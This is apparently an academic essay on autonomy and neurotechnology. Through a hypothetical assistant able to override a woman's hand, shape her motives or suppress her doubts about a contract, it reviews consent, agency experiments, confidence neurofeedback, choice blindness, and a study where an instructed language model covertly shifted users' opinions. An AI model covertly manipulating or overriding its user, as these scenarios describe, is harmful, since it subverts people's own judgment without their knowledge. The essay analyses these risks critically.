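It isn't always clear why the earlier decision should take priority. Mara might reach for the pen because she has just learned that she needs money for an operation and the buyer is about to withdraw. Ulysses knew how the song would distort his judgment and that the effect would pass, whereas Mara only guessed that she might be hasty. Her instruction has less authority if she is responding to something she couldn't have considered when she gave it. A short time limit helps, because waiting until tomorrow will usually do her little harm even if the instruction was a mistake.

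Lavazza's *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (2018) extends a real case into one that tests the limits of advance consent. A woman with a closed-loop stimulator for depression goes to a dear friend's funeral and realises that she isn't really sad and that she has said and done something inappropriate. The device has registered her grief as worsening depression and counteracted it, so other people find her cold.

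She agreed to the device, and it worked as intended. But she wanted relief from depression, and she presumably still wanted to be able to mourn. Her consent covers what happened only if we define what she agreed to by the brain signal the device measures and ignore her reason for agreeing. Richter, who discusses a similar funeral, points out that clinical depression is hard to distinguish from normal sadness even in the brain. Psychiatrists' standard manual also excluded bereavement from the diagnosis of major depression until 2013.

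The woman could make an exception for funerals, but grief might also overcome her when she finds her friend's handwriting in a cookery book. Richter suggests that the device should ask its user before stimulating her brain, but concedes that this seems impractical if it has to ask several times a day.

Patient X's consent fails for a different reason. Her device began doing a different job, whereas the woman at the funeral only failed to foresee an occasion on which hers would do its usual one. X agreed to a device that learns, but not to whatever it learned. Tesink and colleagues compare her to a patient who agrees to have an ovarian cyst removed. If the surgeon notices signs of a disease that isn't life-threatening and performs a second procedure without asking, the patient hasn't consented to it. The comparison is convincing, because otherwise agreeing to a device that learns would mean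 agreeing to anything. Ulysses's consent to the ropes was different because he knew what they would do.

### What the proposed safeguards require

Kiener and Douglas's TRICK framework, which stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics, is for implants that patients agreed to at the start. It draws on the debate about nudges, which are small changes to people's surroundings that influence their choices, such as displaying salad prominently in a cafeteria.

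Transparency requires that a patient know in general what her implant does, although her doctors may sometimes wait to give her the details. She needs to know about each intervention only if knowing helps her. Maya, for example, finds seizure warnings almost as disabling as the seizures themselves, so she chooses a mode in which the implant prevents seizures without telling her.

Rationality concerns whether the implant leaves the person able to respond to reasons. Robert, who has bipolar disorder, is considering a stressful job far from his family and therapist. Whenever the offer makes him anxious, his implant calms him, which unintentionally suppresses his doubts. He becomes indifferent to the risks and takes the job, and his mental health suffers. Taylor uses the same kind of implant to dull his emotions for a while so that he can benefit from therapy after a trauma. Kiener and Douglas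 accept the temporary loss because it supports his autonomy in the long term.

If a patient finds an influence hard to resist, that is a warning sign, and her doctors should check whether the influence keeps her on a course she has chosen, as the student's urge to rest does.

Consent kinetics is about how an implant can affect a patient's consent to treatment. Victor is a pianist whose implant stabilises his mood but dulls his passion for music. It then starts to make his fingers clumsy. Other treatments would preserve his playing, but he no longer cares about it, so he continues to consent to the implant. Kiener and Douglas say it would be reckless for his doctors to just accept his consent, even if he is competent and well informed. They say the doctors should give him more support in deciding, and might discuss the decision with him several times or pause the implant while he makes it.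 Victor could also have given "meta-consent" beforehand, a Ulysses contract in which he says how he wants his doctors to handle his later consent.

For Mara, consent kinetics is the most important of the four requirements, because her assistant could also suppress her doubts about having it. The other requirements have sensible exceptions, but these depend on what the patient wants, so someone has to check whether the implant produced those wants. If Mara never agreed to the assistant, it fails before the framework applies.

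Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose building legal duties into the AI system itself. They focus on brain foundation models, which developers train on large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks. These models can't read arbitrary thoughts, but a model connected to a brain–computer interface could steer its user's choices before she noticed, and she couldn't easily check how it was interpreting her brain signals. The law imposes fiduciary duties on doctors and lawyers because their patients and clients are vulnerable in a similar way.

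The proposed duties are loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would require the system to act entirely for its user's benefit, so it couldn't steer Mara towards a buyer who had paid the manufacturer. A duty of care, as lawyers usually understand it, requires competence and attention, so a mood device that regularly mistook grief for depression might breach it. Confidentiality would prevent the system from revealing Mara's doubts to the buyer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to build these duties into the system's architecture and training, with support from legislation, oversight bodies and changes to corporate governance.

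Even a system perfectly loyal to Mara's benefit could override her for her own good, so to protect her autonomy, the duty of loyalty would have to include her interest in deciding for herself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would probably agree, since they want to protect self-determination. But developers would then need to know which decisions count as her own.

Lavazza's proposal is more limited. He wants implants to detect unauthorised changes to brain activity, stop them and alert someone. This could have protected Alex and Carl, but it wouldn't have helped the woman at the funeral, because nobody had tampered with her device.

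### When good advice replaces judgment

A device could meet all these requirements and still leave someone unable to run her life. In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring", a magical earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than what she would have decided. She follows it in smaller and smaller matters, until it guides even her movements and her judgment has wasted away. Nobody forces her to listen, she has a good reason each time she takes the advice, and her life goes well by ordinary standards.

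Less extreme versions of this could happen with implants. Richter's fictional patient Cora might come to rely on her stimulator so much that she no longer takes an active part in dealing with her depression. Kiener and Douglas imagine Daniel, who controls his own implant and discovers a setting that makes him deeply calm. He uses it more and more, until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. Both cases are invented, so they don't show how often this would happen.

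One reply is that people already rely on other people's judgment. A man who can't read an X-ray trusts his doctor, and someone who worked everything out for herself would have little time left for anything she cared about. Kiener and Douglas allow that people can exercise autonomy "with support from others". People can also lose a skill without losing control, as when a driver who has forgotten how to read a map still decides where to go.

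The reply answers anyone who thinks that relying on advice is itself a loss of autonomy. But the man with the X-ray can ask another doctor, notice that the treatment isn't working, or decide that he would rather live with a bad knee. The earring's wearer has given up these judgments too, so she couldn't tell if the advice became worse. Because she gave them up gradually, there may have been no point at which she would have noticed the change. A good co-agent would have to leave her enough practice in judging for herself that she could still assess its advice and stop following it.

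If Mara keeps some decisions to herself, she will sometimes choose worse than the assistant would have. But if she hands every decision to the assistant, then after ten years of excellent advice she might read the buyer's clause, wait for the assistant to comment, and sign when it doesn't. She would have lost the habit of doubting, so the assistant wouldn't have needed to suppress her doubt.

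## Does feeling in control show who is in control?

The wearer of the earring follows its advice willingly, so she presumably feels in control even after her judgment has wasted away. If Mara's sense of agency were accurate, she could discover an override by noticing that she didn't feel in control. In experiments with muscle stimulation, people usually notice when a machine moves them against their decision, but they are much worse at telling whether they or the machine started a movement they wanted to make anyway.

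### Two accounts of the feeling

According to the comparator model, the feeling of control comes from the system that controls movement. Suppose Mara reaches for a cup. Her brain sends a motor command to her arm and also uses that command to predict what she is about to see and feel. It then compares the prediction with the actual feedback from her eyes, skin and muscles. If they match, the movement feels like her own. If someone jogs her elbow, they don't match, and she feels that something else has moved her arm.

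*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues) contrasts this model with an account that gives the motor system a smaller role, in which people infer that they caused something from whatever cues they have. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed three such cues, summarised in *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019): the thought of acting must come just before the action, what happens must fit the thought, and the thought must be the only apparent cause. If a man wishes a door would close just before a draught shuts it, he has the first two cues. He might briefly feel that he closed it, until he notices an open window and realises there could be another cause.

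The accounts differ about what Mara should feel if she has decided to sign and the assistant moves her hand before she does. On the comparator model, she should feel in control if she has already sent the motor command and the feedback arrives only slightly earlier than she predicted, because it otherwise matches her prediction. If she hasn't sent the command, she has made no prediction for the feedback to match, and the movement should feel alien.

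On the inference account, her decision could be enough to make her feel in control, even if she never sent the command. She thought of signing, her hand signed, and if she can't feel the current, she knows of no other cause. But she should lose the feeling if the current tingles or someone tells her about it.

An experiment by Wegner and others, described in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), fits the inference account better. Each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter, standing behind, reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions that previewed each movement. The comparator model doesn't easily explain this feeling, because they had sent no commands to those arms. They probably didn't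 believe the arms were theirs, though, so they may have felt in control without being fooled.

Didion and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Nielsen, in which participants drew while a mirror secretly showed them someone else's hand. They took the hand for their own even when it moved differently from theirs. Under a simple version of the comparator model, the mismatch should have shown them that the hand wasn't theirs.

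The two accounts may explain different things. Many researchers now distinguish a feeling of agency, which accompanies a movement without reflection, from a judgement of agency, which a person makes when she asks herself who did it. Comparing feedback with a prediction might produce the feeling, while inference produces the judgement. This is a sensible compromise, but it means Mara's feeling and judgement could disagree.

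### Movements that a machine started

Kasahara and colleagues tested how early a machine can move someone before the person stops feeling responsible for the movement. Twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared, while electrodes on the forearm made the ring finger bend. The current came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors masked the tingling. After each of 50 taps, participants rated their part in it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

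When the current came at the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, by which time participants would normally have tapped anyway, the average was 6.8. When the current made people tap up to 80 milliseconds sooner than they would have alone, the average was still 5.1, although individual ratings varied a lot. When it made them tap 160 milliseconds sooner, the average fell to 1.9. One participant reported not noticing the stimulation on taps rated 7, even though the current had acted first on many of them.

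A second study, with twelve new people, tested whether the current was causing the taps. The current came 160 milliseconds after the target. In one condition participants tried to tap, and in another they relaxed and let the current bend the finger. Reaction times did not differ significantly between these conditions, so the current seems to have set the timing in both. Yet participants felt significantly more control when they tried to tap than when they relaxed, when they felt almost none (an average of 1.1).

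So people can feel in control of a movement that a machine started. But the participants' error was small. They wanted to tap and would have done so less than a tenth of a second later, so the machine changed only the timing of the tap.

These results don't show which of the two accounts is right, because a person who is trying to tap has both the thought of tapping and a command that she has sent or is about to send, while a person who relaxes has neither. The results do show that a general intention isn't enough to make a person feel in control of an action. Participants intended throughout to tap whenever the target appeared, but they disowned the tap if the current came too early. Similarly, even if Mara had decided on Monday to sign on Friday, she would probably be alarmed when her hand reached for the pen on Wednesday.

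Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave participants no choice about what to do. In *Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021), participants chose between two answers by tapping with the left or right hand. The task was a version of the Stroop test, in which people usually name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The stimulator could make the participant tap with the hand they wanted to use or with the other one. When the participant and the stimulator both gave the right answer, participants tended to claim the tap as their own. When the answers differed, participants attributed the tap to whichever had been faster.

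This tendency to claim successes is easier to explain as an inference than as a comparison of feedback, because a tap feels much the same whether or not the answer is right. Similarly, if the sale turned out well, Mara might become more confident that she had signed the contract herself.

The closest experiment to movement override tested Myo Action, the system in which a user's own muscle signal triggers the current. Tanaka and colleagues asked twelve people to press a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. For comparison, they also used a stimulator that fired at a fixed delay of about 179 milliseconds after the light, whatever its colour. Participants rated their control over each press from 1 to 7.

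With fixed timing, the average rating was 3.5 on green trials and 1.5 on red ones, where the current made people press after they had decided not to. They rarely managed to resist it. Overall, they responded correctly about half the time, as a machine that always presses would. With Myo Action, the averages were 5.3 on green trials and 6.1 on red ones.

The ratings for red trials suggest that people readily notice a machine acting against their decision. The green trials are more puzzling, because people felt little control even though the machine did what they wanted. Six participants were unsure whether they or the current had started the movement. Bad timing doesn't seem to fully explain this, since the current made them only about 26 milliseconds faster on average, well within the range that Kasahara and colleagues found tolerable. Participants may have felt less control on green trials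 because they had learned from the red ones that the machine would press regardless of what they wanted. However, the studies are only loosely comparable, given the sample of twelve and the different rating question.

Three participants also said that the red trials made them less engaged with the task. One stopped paying attention because noticing the override made no difference to what their finger did. Someone who lived with movement override might stop paying attention for the same reason.

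Interfering with the brain can leave more of the feeling of control intact than interfering with the muscle. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulses were too weak to move anyone but prepared participants to react slightly faster. Participants kept more of their sense of agency than they did with muscle stimulation. This is expected under the comparator model, because they still made the movement themselves and got the feedback they predicted. However, the pulses sped up reactions by only about 8 milliseconds, and the technique hasn't yet been shown to preserve the feeling when people have to make a decision.

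Brain–computer interfaces may make a machine's contribution even harder to notice. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017), in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, define these as devices that detect brain signals conveying an intention and translate them into a machine's actions. Suppose a paralysed man uses one to type, and the software guesses the next word from the rest of the sentence instead of from his brain signals. If he was thinking of that word, then on the inference account he should feel that he typed it. He also gets no feedback from a moving finger that could show him otherwise.

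### Control that people have but don't feel

People can also control an action without feeling that they do. Coyle and colleagues cite a patient with schizophrenia who reported, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". Healthy people have milder versions of this experience, such as when they push the pointer on a Ouija board without feeling that they are moving it.

If Mara said that her hand had signed by itself, the buyer could reply that people sometimes say this about movements they made themselves. Her report would be good evidence that something was wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant had moved her hand or only disturbed her sense of agency.

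Even a partner that usually doesn't act can reduce a person's feeling of control. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them points. The participants worked either alone or with "Bobby", a cartoon face they believed was an artificial partner. Bobby could also stop the circle, but he was programmed to respond on only 30 per cent of trials, and only once the circle was close to its maximum size.

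Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which participants had stopped the circle themselves. The 123 people in the first experiment rated their control over the outcome at an average of 69 out of 100 when alone and 63 when Bobby could step in. In a second experiment, with 102 people, the averages were 72 and 62. When Bobby watched but couldn't act, the average was 70, close to the rating for being alone. So participants felt less control because they thought Bobby could act, and his presence alone made little difference.

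These participants may not have been mistaken. They caused the circle to stop just as they did when alone, but they were no longer the only ones who could stop it. A republican like Pettit might say they were right to report less control, at least if Bobby had been able to frustrate their choices. The inference account explains the results easily, since a second possible cause makes it less clear that one's own thought was responsible.

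The first experiment also produced a surprising rating in the opposite direction. When participants just watched the circle stop on its own, they still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average, with very large differences between people. Some may have misunderstood the question, which is a risk in an online study. But if the scale doesn't reliably give zero when people have no control, we shouldn't read much into a single person's score.

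### Measuring the feeling by the clock

Some researchers try to avoid such problems by measuring the sense of agency indirectly. When someone presses a button and hears a beep a moment later, she usually experiences the two events as closer together than they were. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard called this intentional binding. He found that when the movement is involuntary, for instance when a machine pushes down the person's finger, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

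One way to measure binding uses a small clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. The participant presses a button and reports where the hand was at that moment. In some trials the press causes a beep, and in others it doesn't. She also reports when she heard the beep, both when she caused it and when the computer played it unprompted. If she places her press 15 milliseconds later when it causes a beep, and places the beep 28 milliseconds earlier when she caused it, the total binding is 43 milliseconds. A quicker method is to ask people to estimate the interval between the press and the beep.

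*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) reports an experiment in which 19 people caused a beep by pressing a button or tapping their own arm. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later. Binding averaged 43 milliseconds for the button and 109 for the arm. Coyle concludes that people feel more in control when they use their skin as an input device, which may be right. But participants had the same control over the beep in both conditions, so if binding measures a feeling of control, that feeling can more than double without any change in actual control.

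Critics doubt that binding measures agency at all. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which people perceived a shorter interval between a cause and its effect even when nobody had acted intentionally. In another experiment, involuntary movements produced about as much binding as voluntary ones, though a later study found the opposite. Binding might therefore show only that someone perceives one event as the cause of another. Defenders reply that researchers can isolate the contribution of intentional action by including a comparison condition with the same causal structure but no intentional action. That is a reasonable defence of a carefully designed experiment, but it doesn't justify using binding alone to decide whether a particular movement was voluntary.

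Bobby's effect on binding adds to the doubts. After each trial, participants held down a key for as long as they thought the interval between the tone and the circle's change of colour had lasted. In the first experiment, they reproduced 98 per cent of the true interval on average when they worked alone and 91 per cent when Bobby could act. In the second, the figures were 89 and 84 per cent. A shorter reproduced interval means more binding, so by this measure their sense of agency was stronger when Bobby could act, although they rated their control lower. The increase in binding was small, and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker than for the fall in ratings.

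Le and colleagues suggest that the two measures capture different processes. When Bobby was present, participants could have left him to stop the circle, so stopping it themselves was more of a choice, and earlier research had linked choice with stronger binding. They think participants' ratings fell because they shared responsibility for the outcome with him. This explanation is plausible, but the two measures still give different answers about how much control participants felt.

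The measures also give different results when people tell a computer what to do, as a wearer of Human Operator does. In the second of two experiments by Didion and colleagues, 47 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to collect points. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. A synthetic voice then said "left" or "right", and the ghost moved that way.

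Participants showed binding between their key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. Yet when asked who had caused the ghost to move, they mostly said they had when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it otherwise. Their considered judgement seems better than the timing measure here, because it distinguishes the rounds in which they decided where the ghost went. An earlier experiment with 35 people and a less meaningful task also found no binding for the final movement.

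This absence of binding might not mean that participants felt no agency over the ghost. The interval they estimated began with the computer's voice and ended with the ghost's movement, and neither event was their own action.

Better measures might resolve some of these disputes, but they would only capture more accurately what people feel. Mara wants to know who controlled her signature. A perfect measure of her feeling of control would help her only if that feeling reliably indicated who was in control.

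### Sharing control by degrees

An assistant can also contribute only part of a person's movement. In another experiment that Coyle describes, participants moved a mouse pointer to targets on a screen while the computer pulled the pointer toward them. The experiment used four levels of assistance, from none to a very obvious pull. Participants' estimates of the interval between hitting a target and hearing a beep suggested that, as assistance increased, they kept their sense of agency up to a point and then lost some of it, even though the computer had correctly identified where they wanted to go.

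Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured the machine's share precisely. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object, while software calculated the direct route. The arm followed a mixture of the two commands:

$$a_{output} = \alpha \cdot a_{robot} + (1-\alpha) \cdot a_{user}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the software's share of control over the arm's direction. At 0 the person steers alone, at 0.25 the software has a quarter of the control, and at 1 the software determines the direction. The arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick.

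Participants tried the arm twice in a row and said which time it had helped more. When the robot's share of control differed by 0.1, most thought it had helped equally both times. When the share differed by 0.2 or more, most answered correctly. Participants also rated their own control lower as the robot's share increased, so their feeling of control roughly matched how much they had.

But they didn't notice small changes. A system that raised its share of control by a tenth each week might take over most of someone's movements without any single step being obvious to her. Collier and colleagues compared consecutive attempts and didn't test such a slow change. It could be harder to detect, because she would have to compare today's feeling with a memory from weeks ago.

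Participants felt more in control when the arm took a longer, less efficient route, which happened mostly when they steered with little help. Someone who relied on this feeling to choose a device might therefore reject useful assistance. But people don't always want as much control as possible. When participants could set the robot's share of control with a dial, the average setting was at or near 0.5 in just over half of the trials and around 1 in a fifth. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants left the setting unchanged during the task, so many may simply have accepted the starting setting.

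### What Mara would notice

Mara would probably notice movement override if she had decided not to sign. Participants in the Myo Action study felt almost no control when the current made them press against their decision. Signing takes much longer than a press, so she would have more time to notice that her hand wasn't doing what she wanted. She would probably also notice if the assistant froze her hand, because she would be trying to move it without getting the feedback she expected, but the experimenters didn't test this.

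If she wanted to sign, the assistant might set her hand moving just before she would have, and she could easily miss this and think she had started the movement herself. Writing the whole signature unnoticed would be much harder, because the assistant would have to match the movements she was about to make, stroke by stroke.

If Mara doesn't know about the standby override and signs willingly, she will feel in control of her hand, and she will be right. If she knows about it, she may feel less in control, as people did with Bobby. But that feeling would depend on what she believed about the assistant. If the manufacturer falsely told her that it had removed the standby function, she might feel in control again even though the assistant could still override her.

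On both accounts, motive shaping and doubt suppression should leave her sense of agency intact. She sends the command to her hand and gets the feedback she predicted. She also thinks of signing before she signs, and she knows of no other cause. Her feeling of control is accurate in that she does move her own hand, but it isn't evidence of where her motives came from or what happened to her doubts.

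If the assistant produces a feeling of resistance in her, she might feel less in control than she is. Suppose she signs for her own reasons while the assistant makes her feel reluctant. Her movement would match her prediction, but the reluctance wouldn't fit what her hand was doing. On the inference account, this mismatch could weaken her feeling of having signed, even though nothing had interfered with her reasons or her hand.

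None of these experimenters tried to change what participants wanted, so we can only predict from the two accounts what Mara would feel under motive shaping. To test that prediction, researchers would have to influence people's choices as well as their muscles. Volunteers could repeatedly choose between two charities and press a key to give one of them a small sum. In some blocks of trials the system would do nothing, and in others it would move the person's finger towards the charity they had chosen or towards the other one. In the rest, it would use a method already known to shift such choices, with no sign the person could see or feel. The volunteers would agree to all this beforehand but wouldn't know which block was which.

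After each block, participants would bet on whether the system had interfered and how. Unlike a rating of 3.5 out of 7, a bet can be marked right or wrong. Bets on the untouched blocks would show how often people wrongly suspect interference. Muscle sensors would record which movements the current had started. Nobody could tell which individual choices the system had changed, but researchers could compare how often people chose each charity in the influenced and untouched blocks.

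If the two accounts are right, volunteers should do well when the current moves them to the wrong charity and worse when it moves them to the right one. When the system has changed their choice, they should do no better than chance. If they did better than chance even then, Mara could notice motive shaping in some way that neither account explains.

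## Can doubts be weakened without the person noticing?

People usually notice when a machine moves them against their decision. But if the assistant weakens Mara's doubt about the contract, her hand's movement won't contradict any decision she has made. To detect the interference, she would have to notice that she was less worried than she should be. Researchers have made people more confident in their mistakes, apparently without their noticing, but the effect was small and the task was simple. In none of the studies described here did researchers remove a specific objection on demand.

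### Doubt as an estimate

We can treat a doubt as a person's estimate of the probability that she is wrong. Suppose Mara reads the clause that lets the buyer delay payment for a year and is inclined to accept it. A doubt of 0.5 means she thinks there is an even chance that accepting it is a mistake. If she objected every time she had a slight doubt, she would never sign anything, so suppose she objects only when her doubt passes 0.3.

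Suppose the assistant halves all her estimates. Her doubt about the clause falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and she says nothing. But she has still read the clause, asked herself whether anything was wrong with it and reached an answer. She does the same whenever she checks something, so she will feel that she checked.

She would still raise her strongest doubts after they were halved. If a clause gave the house away for nothing, her doubt might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and she would still object. She would stop voicing only the doubts that were between 0.3 and 0.6 before halving. Her doubts would also stay in the same order, so if a lawyer asked her which clause she liked least, she would still point to the delayed payment, even though it no longer seemed worth raising.

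Her doubts could also fail by no longer being stronger when she is wrong. The table shows both failures for four clauses she is inclined to accept.

| Clause | Is accepting it a mistake? | Normal doubt | All doubts halved | Doubts no longer track mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer may delay payment for a year | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mara pays the buyer's legal fees | Yes | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
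| The buyer keeps the garden shed | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mara hands over the keys on the day of the sale | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Normally, Mara objects to the two bad clauses. When the assistant halves her doubts, she objects to none. In the last column, she objects to two clauses, as usual, and her average doubt hasn't changed. She may therefore seem as careful as ever, but she is objecting needlessly to the keys and has missed the delayed payment.

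Psychologists call this kind of tracking metacognition, the ability to recognise when one's own thinking has succeeded. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy can mislead, because it also reflects habits such as giving high ratings to everything. They review measures designed to avoid this problem. One measure is how often a randomly chosen mistake comes with more doubt than a randomly chosen correct judgment. In Mara's normal state, the bad clause gets more doubt in all four possible pairs. The same is true after halving, but in the last column it gets more doubt in only two of the four, which is no better than chance. A psychologist who used only this measure would therefore miss the halving and catch only the failure in the last column.

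Mara could also keep quiet because her threshold had risen. If she started to object only when her estimate passed 0.6, she would be silent about the same clauses as she is after her estimates are halved, but she would still feel each doubt at full strength. So a person's silence alone doesn't show that her doubts have weakened.

The assistant in Mara's story has to be more precise than any of this, weakening her doubt about one clause without affecting her other doubts. Over hundreds of judgments, one missing doubt would hardly affect any overall score.

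### Changing confidence through the brain

The strongest evidence that someone's doubts can shrink without her knowledge comes from an experiment reported in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016). Participants lay in a brain scanner, judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. An algorithm learned which patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal parts of each person's brain went with high confidence. Ten of the 17 participants went on to the next stage. The others couldn't or didn't want to return, or the algorithm couldn't detect their confidence well enough.

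The researchers then asked these ten people to make a disc on a screen grow by changing their brain activity in any way they could. A larger disc earned them more money, but the researchers didn't tell them what made it grow. On two consecutive days, it grew when a person's brain activity resembled her own high-confidence pattern. On two other days, at least a week earlier or later, it grew when her activity resembled her low-confidence pattern. Some people did the high-confidence training first, and others did the low-confidence training first. Everyone judged more dots before and after each kind of training.

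Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of the 20 cases, and a result at least this good would happen by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time. According to the researchers' model, high-confidence training in the first week raised confidence ratings by 0.37 points, or about a fifth. Accuracy didn't change, and most of the effect on confidence remained a week later.

The participants didn't seem to know what had happened. When asked which kind of training they had done first, five answered correctly and four incorrectly. Their descriptions of how they had made the disc grow showed no knowledge of its purpose either. Nine answers are too few to rule out that some participants suspected something. Guessing the order of the training is also a different task from noticing that one's doubts have weakened.

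The experiment bears on both failures in the table. Confidence rose mainly on wrong answers, and after high-confidence training people's ratings were a poorer guide to whether they were right. If that pattern is real, the training weakened doubts most where people needed them. The pattern also suggests that people hadn't just changed their threshold for calling themselves confident. Cortese and colleagues point out that such a change should not have affected their measure of how well confidence tracked accuracy. Halving every doubt should not have affected it either, so the training seems to have weakened doubts unevenly.

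However, this part of the evidence is weak. The difference between right and wrong answers fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't show that high-confidence training harmed tracking more than low-confidence training. Training people to be less confident worked only about a third as well as training them to be more confident.

The effect would also rarely be large enough to stop Mara from objecting. If her assistant weakened all her doubts by a fifth, her doubt about the delayed payment would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and she would still object. But her doubt about the legal fees would fall from 0.35 to 0.28, and she would let that clause through. Cortese's volunteers had to work for a reward in a scanner for days to become slightly more confident in their judgments about dots.

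Researchers have also disturbed confidence without training. Cortese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which magnetic pulses to the front of the brain made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, without changing accuracy itself. This resembles the last column of the table, but the pulses may simply have added noise. In another experiment, pulses to a different frontal area made confidence a better guide to accuracy, so a device of this sort might one day help people monitor themselves.

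Electrodes inside the brain can have much faster and stronger effects. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Ten days after her surgery, doctors were testing each contact on her electrodes to find the best place to stimulate. When they sent current through a contact two millimetres below the spot that relieved her symptoms, she looked profoundly sad within five seconds, and soon she was crying and saying that she no longer wished to live.

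A doctor asked why she was crying and whether she was in pain. She replied, "No, I'm fed up with life, I've had enough." The despair was gone less than 90 seconds after the current stopped. She then laughed and joked for several minutes and playfully pulled the examiner's tie. She remembered the whole episode.

This patient explained her despair in terms of her life, but an electrode was causing it. She seems to have taken the despair for her own judgment, though the doctors don't report asking her where she thought it came from. They repeated the stimulation on two later days, with her consent but without telling her whether the current was real. The despair returned every time the current was real and never when it was simulated. So she wasn't protected from the effect by having agreed to an experiment on it.

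This case falls far short of showing that stimulation can suppress doubts. The current gave the patient a terrible feeling and didn't weaken a doubt. The change was also obvious to everyone in the room, whereas an assistant that suppressed Mara's doubts would need to leave her looking and feeling normal. The patient was the only one of 20 at the hospital who reacted like this, and the doctors found the site by accident. Even if there is a site where stimulation weakens doubts, nothing in this case suggests that it would affect a doubt about a contract without also affecting one about a plumber's bill.

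### Defending an answer one didn't give

People can also miss things they would normally object to even when nobody has touched their brains. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they handed back the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain the choice. On some of these occasions they had secretly swapped the photographs, and participants sometimes explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

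People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Participants didn't detect most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

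An assistant could use a similar trick on Mara if it managed her documents. Suppose she writes on Monday that she won't accept a delay in payment, and the assistant changes her note to say the delay is fine. When she reads the note on Friday, she may start thinking of reasons why the delay is fine. Her doubt from Monday would then have no influence on Friday, even though the assistant hadn't altered anything in her head.

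But choice blindness shows only that people often fail to form a justified doubt, not that a doubt they already had became weaker. People don't expect the answers on a sheet of paper to change, so participants probably thought it unlikely from the start that the sheet was wrong. Some may not have cared much about the question, and others may have thought they had misread it.

It also does not always work. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people answered 12 questions and then justified some of their answers. Participants noticed that something was wrong in 53 of the 131 cases where the researchers had altered the answer, although 48 people missed at least one alteration. None of those who had said which presidential candidate they would vote for changed their minds by the end.

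More worryingly, participants who noticed the wrong answer put it down to their own mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. If Mara notices that her note doesn't match what she remembers, she may likewise decide that she wrote it carelessly, without suspecting the assistant.

### Suggestions and agreement from AI systems

Mara's assistant might not need to alter her notes if it could change her opinion while she was writing them. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this kind of influence on a total of 2,582 people in two experiments, published in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others wrote with a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour standardised tests. It kept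 suggesting the next couple of dozen words, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided. This happened even among the 30 per cent or so who never accepted a suggestion. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the shift.

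In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the model's, while those of the control group did not change. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

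These large experiments provide good evidence that people can miss an influence on their opinions. They don't show what happened to people's doubts, because the researchers measured only people's final opinions. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations. People might have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it, or the suggestions might have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The last explanation is the closest to doubt suppression. If a woman writing about the death penalty keeps seeing reasons to abolish it, she may not think of the reasons to keep it. But the experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

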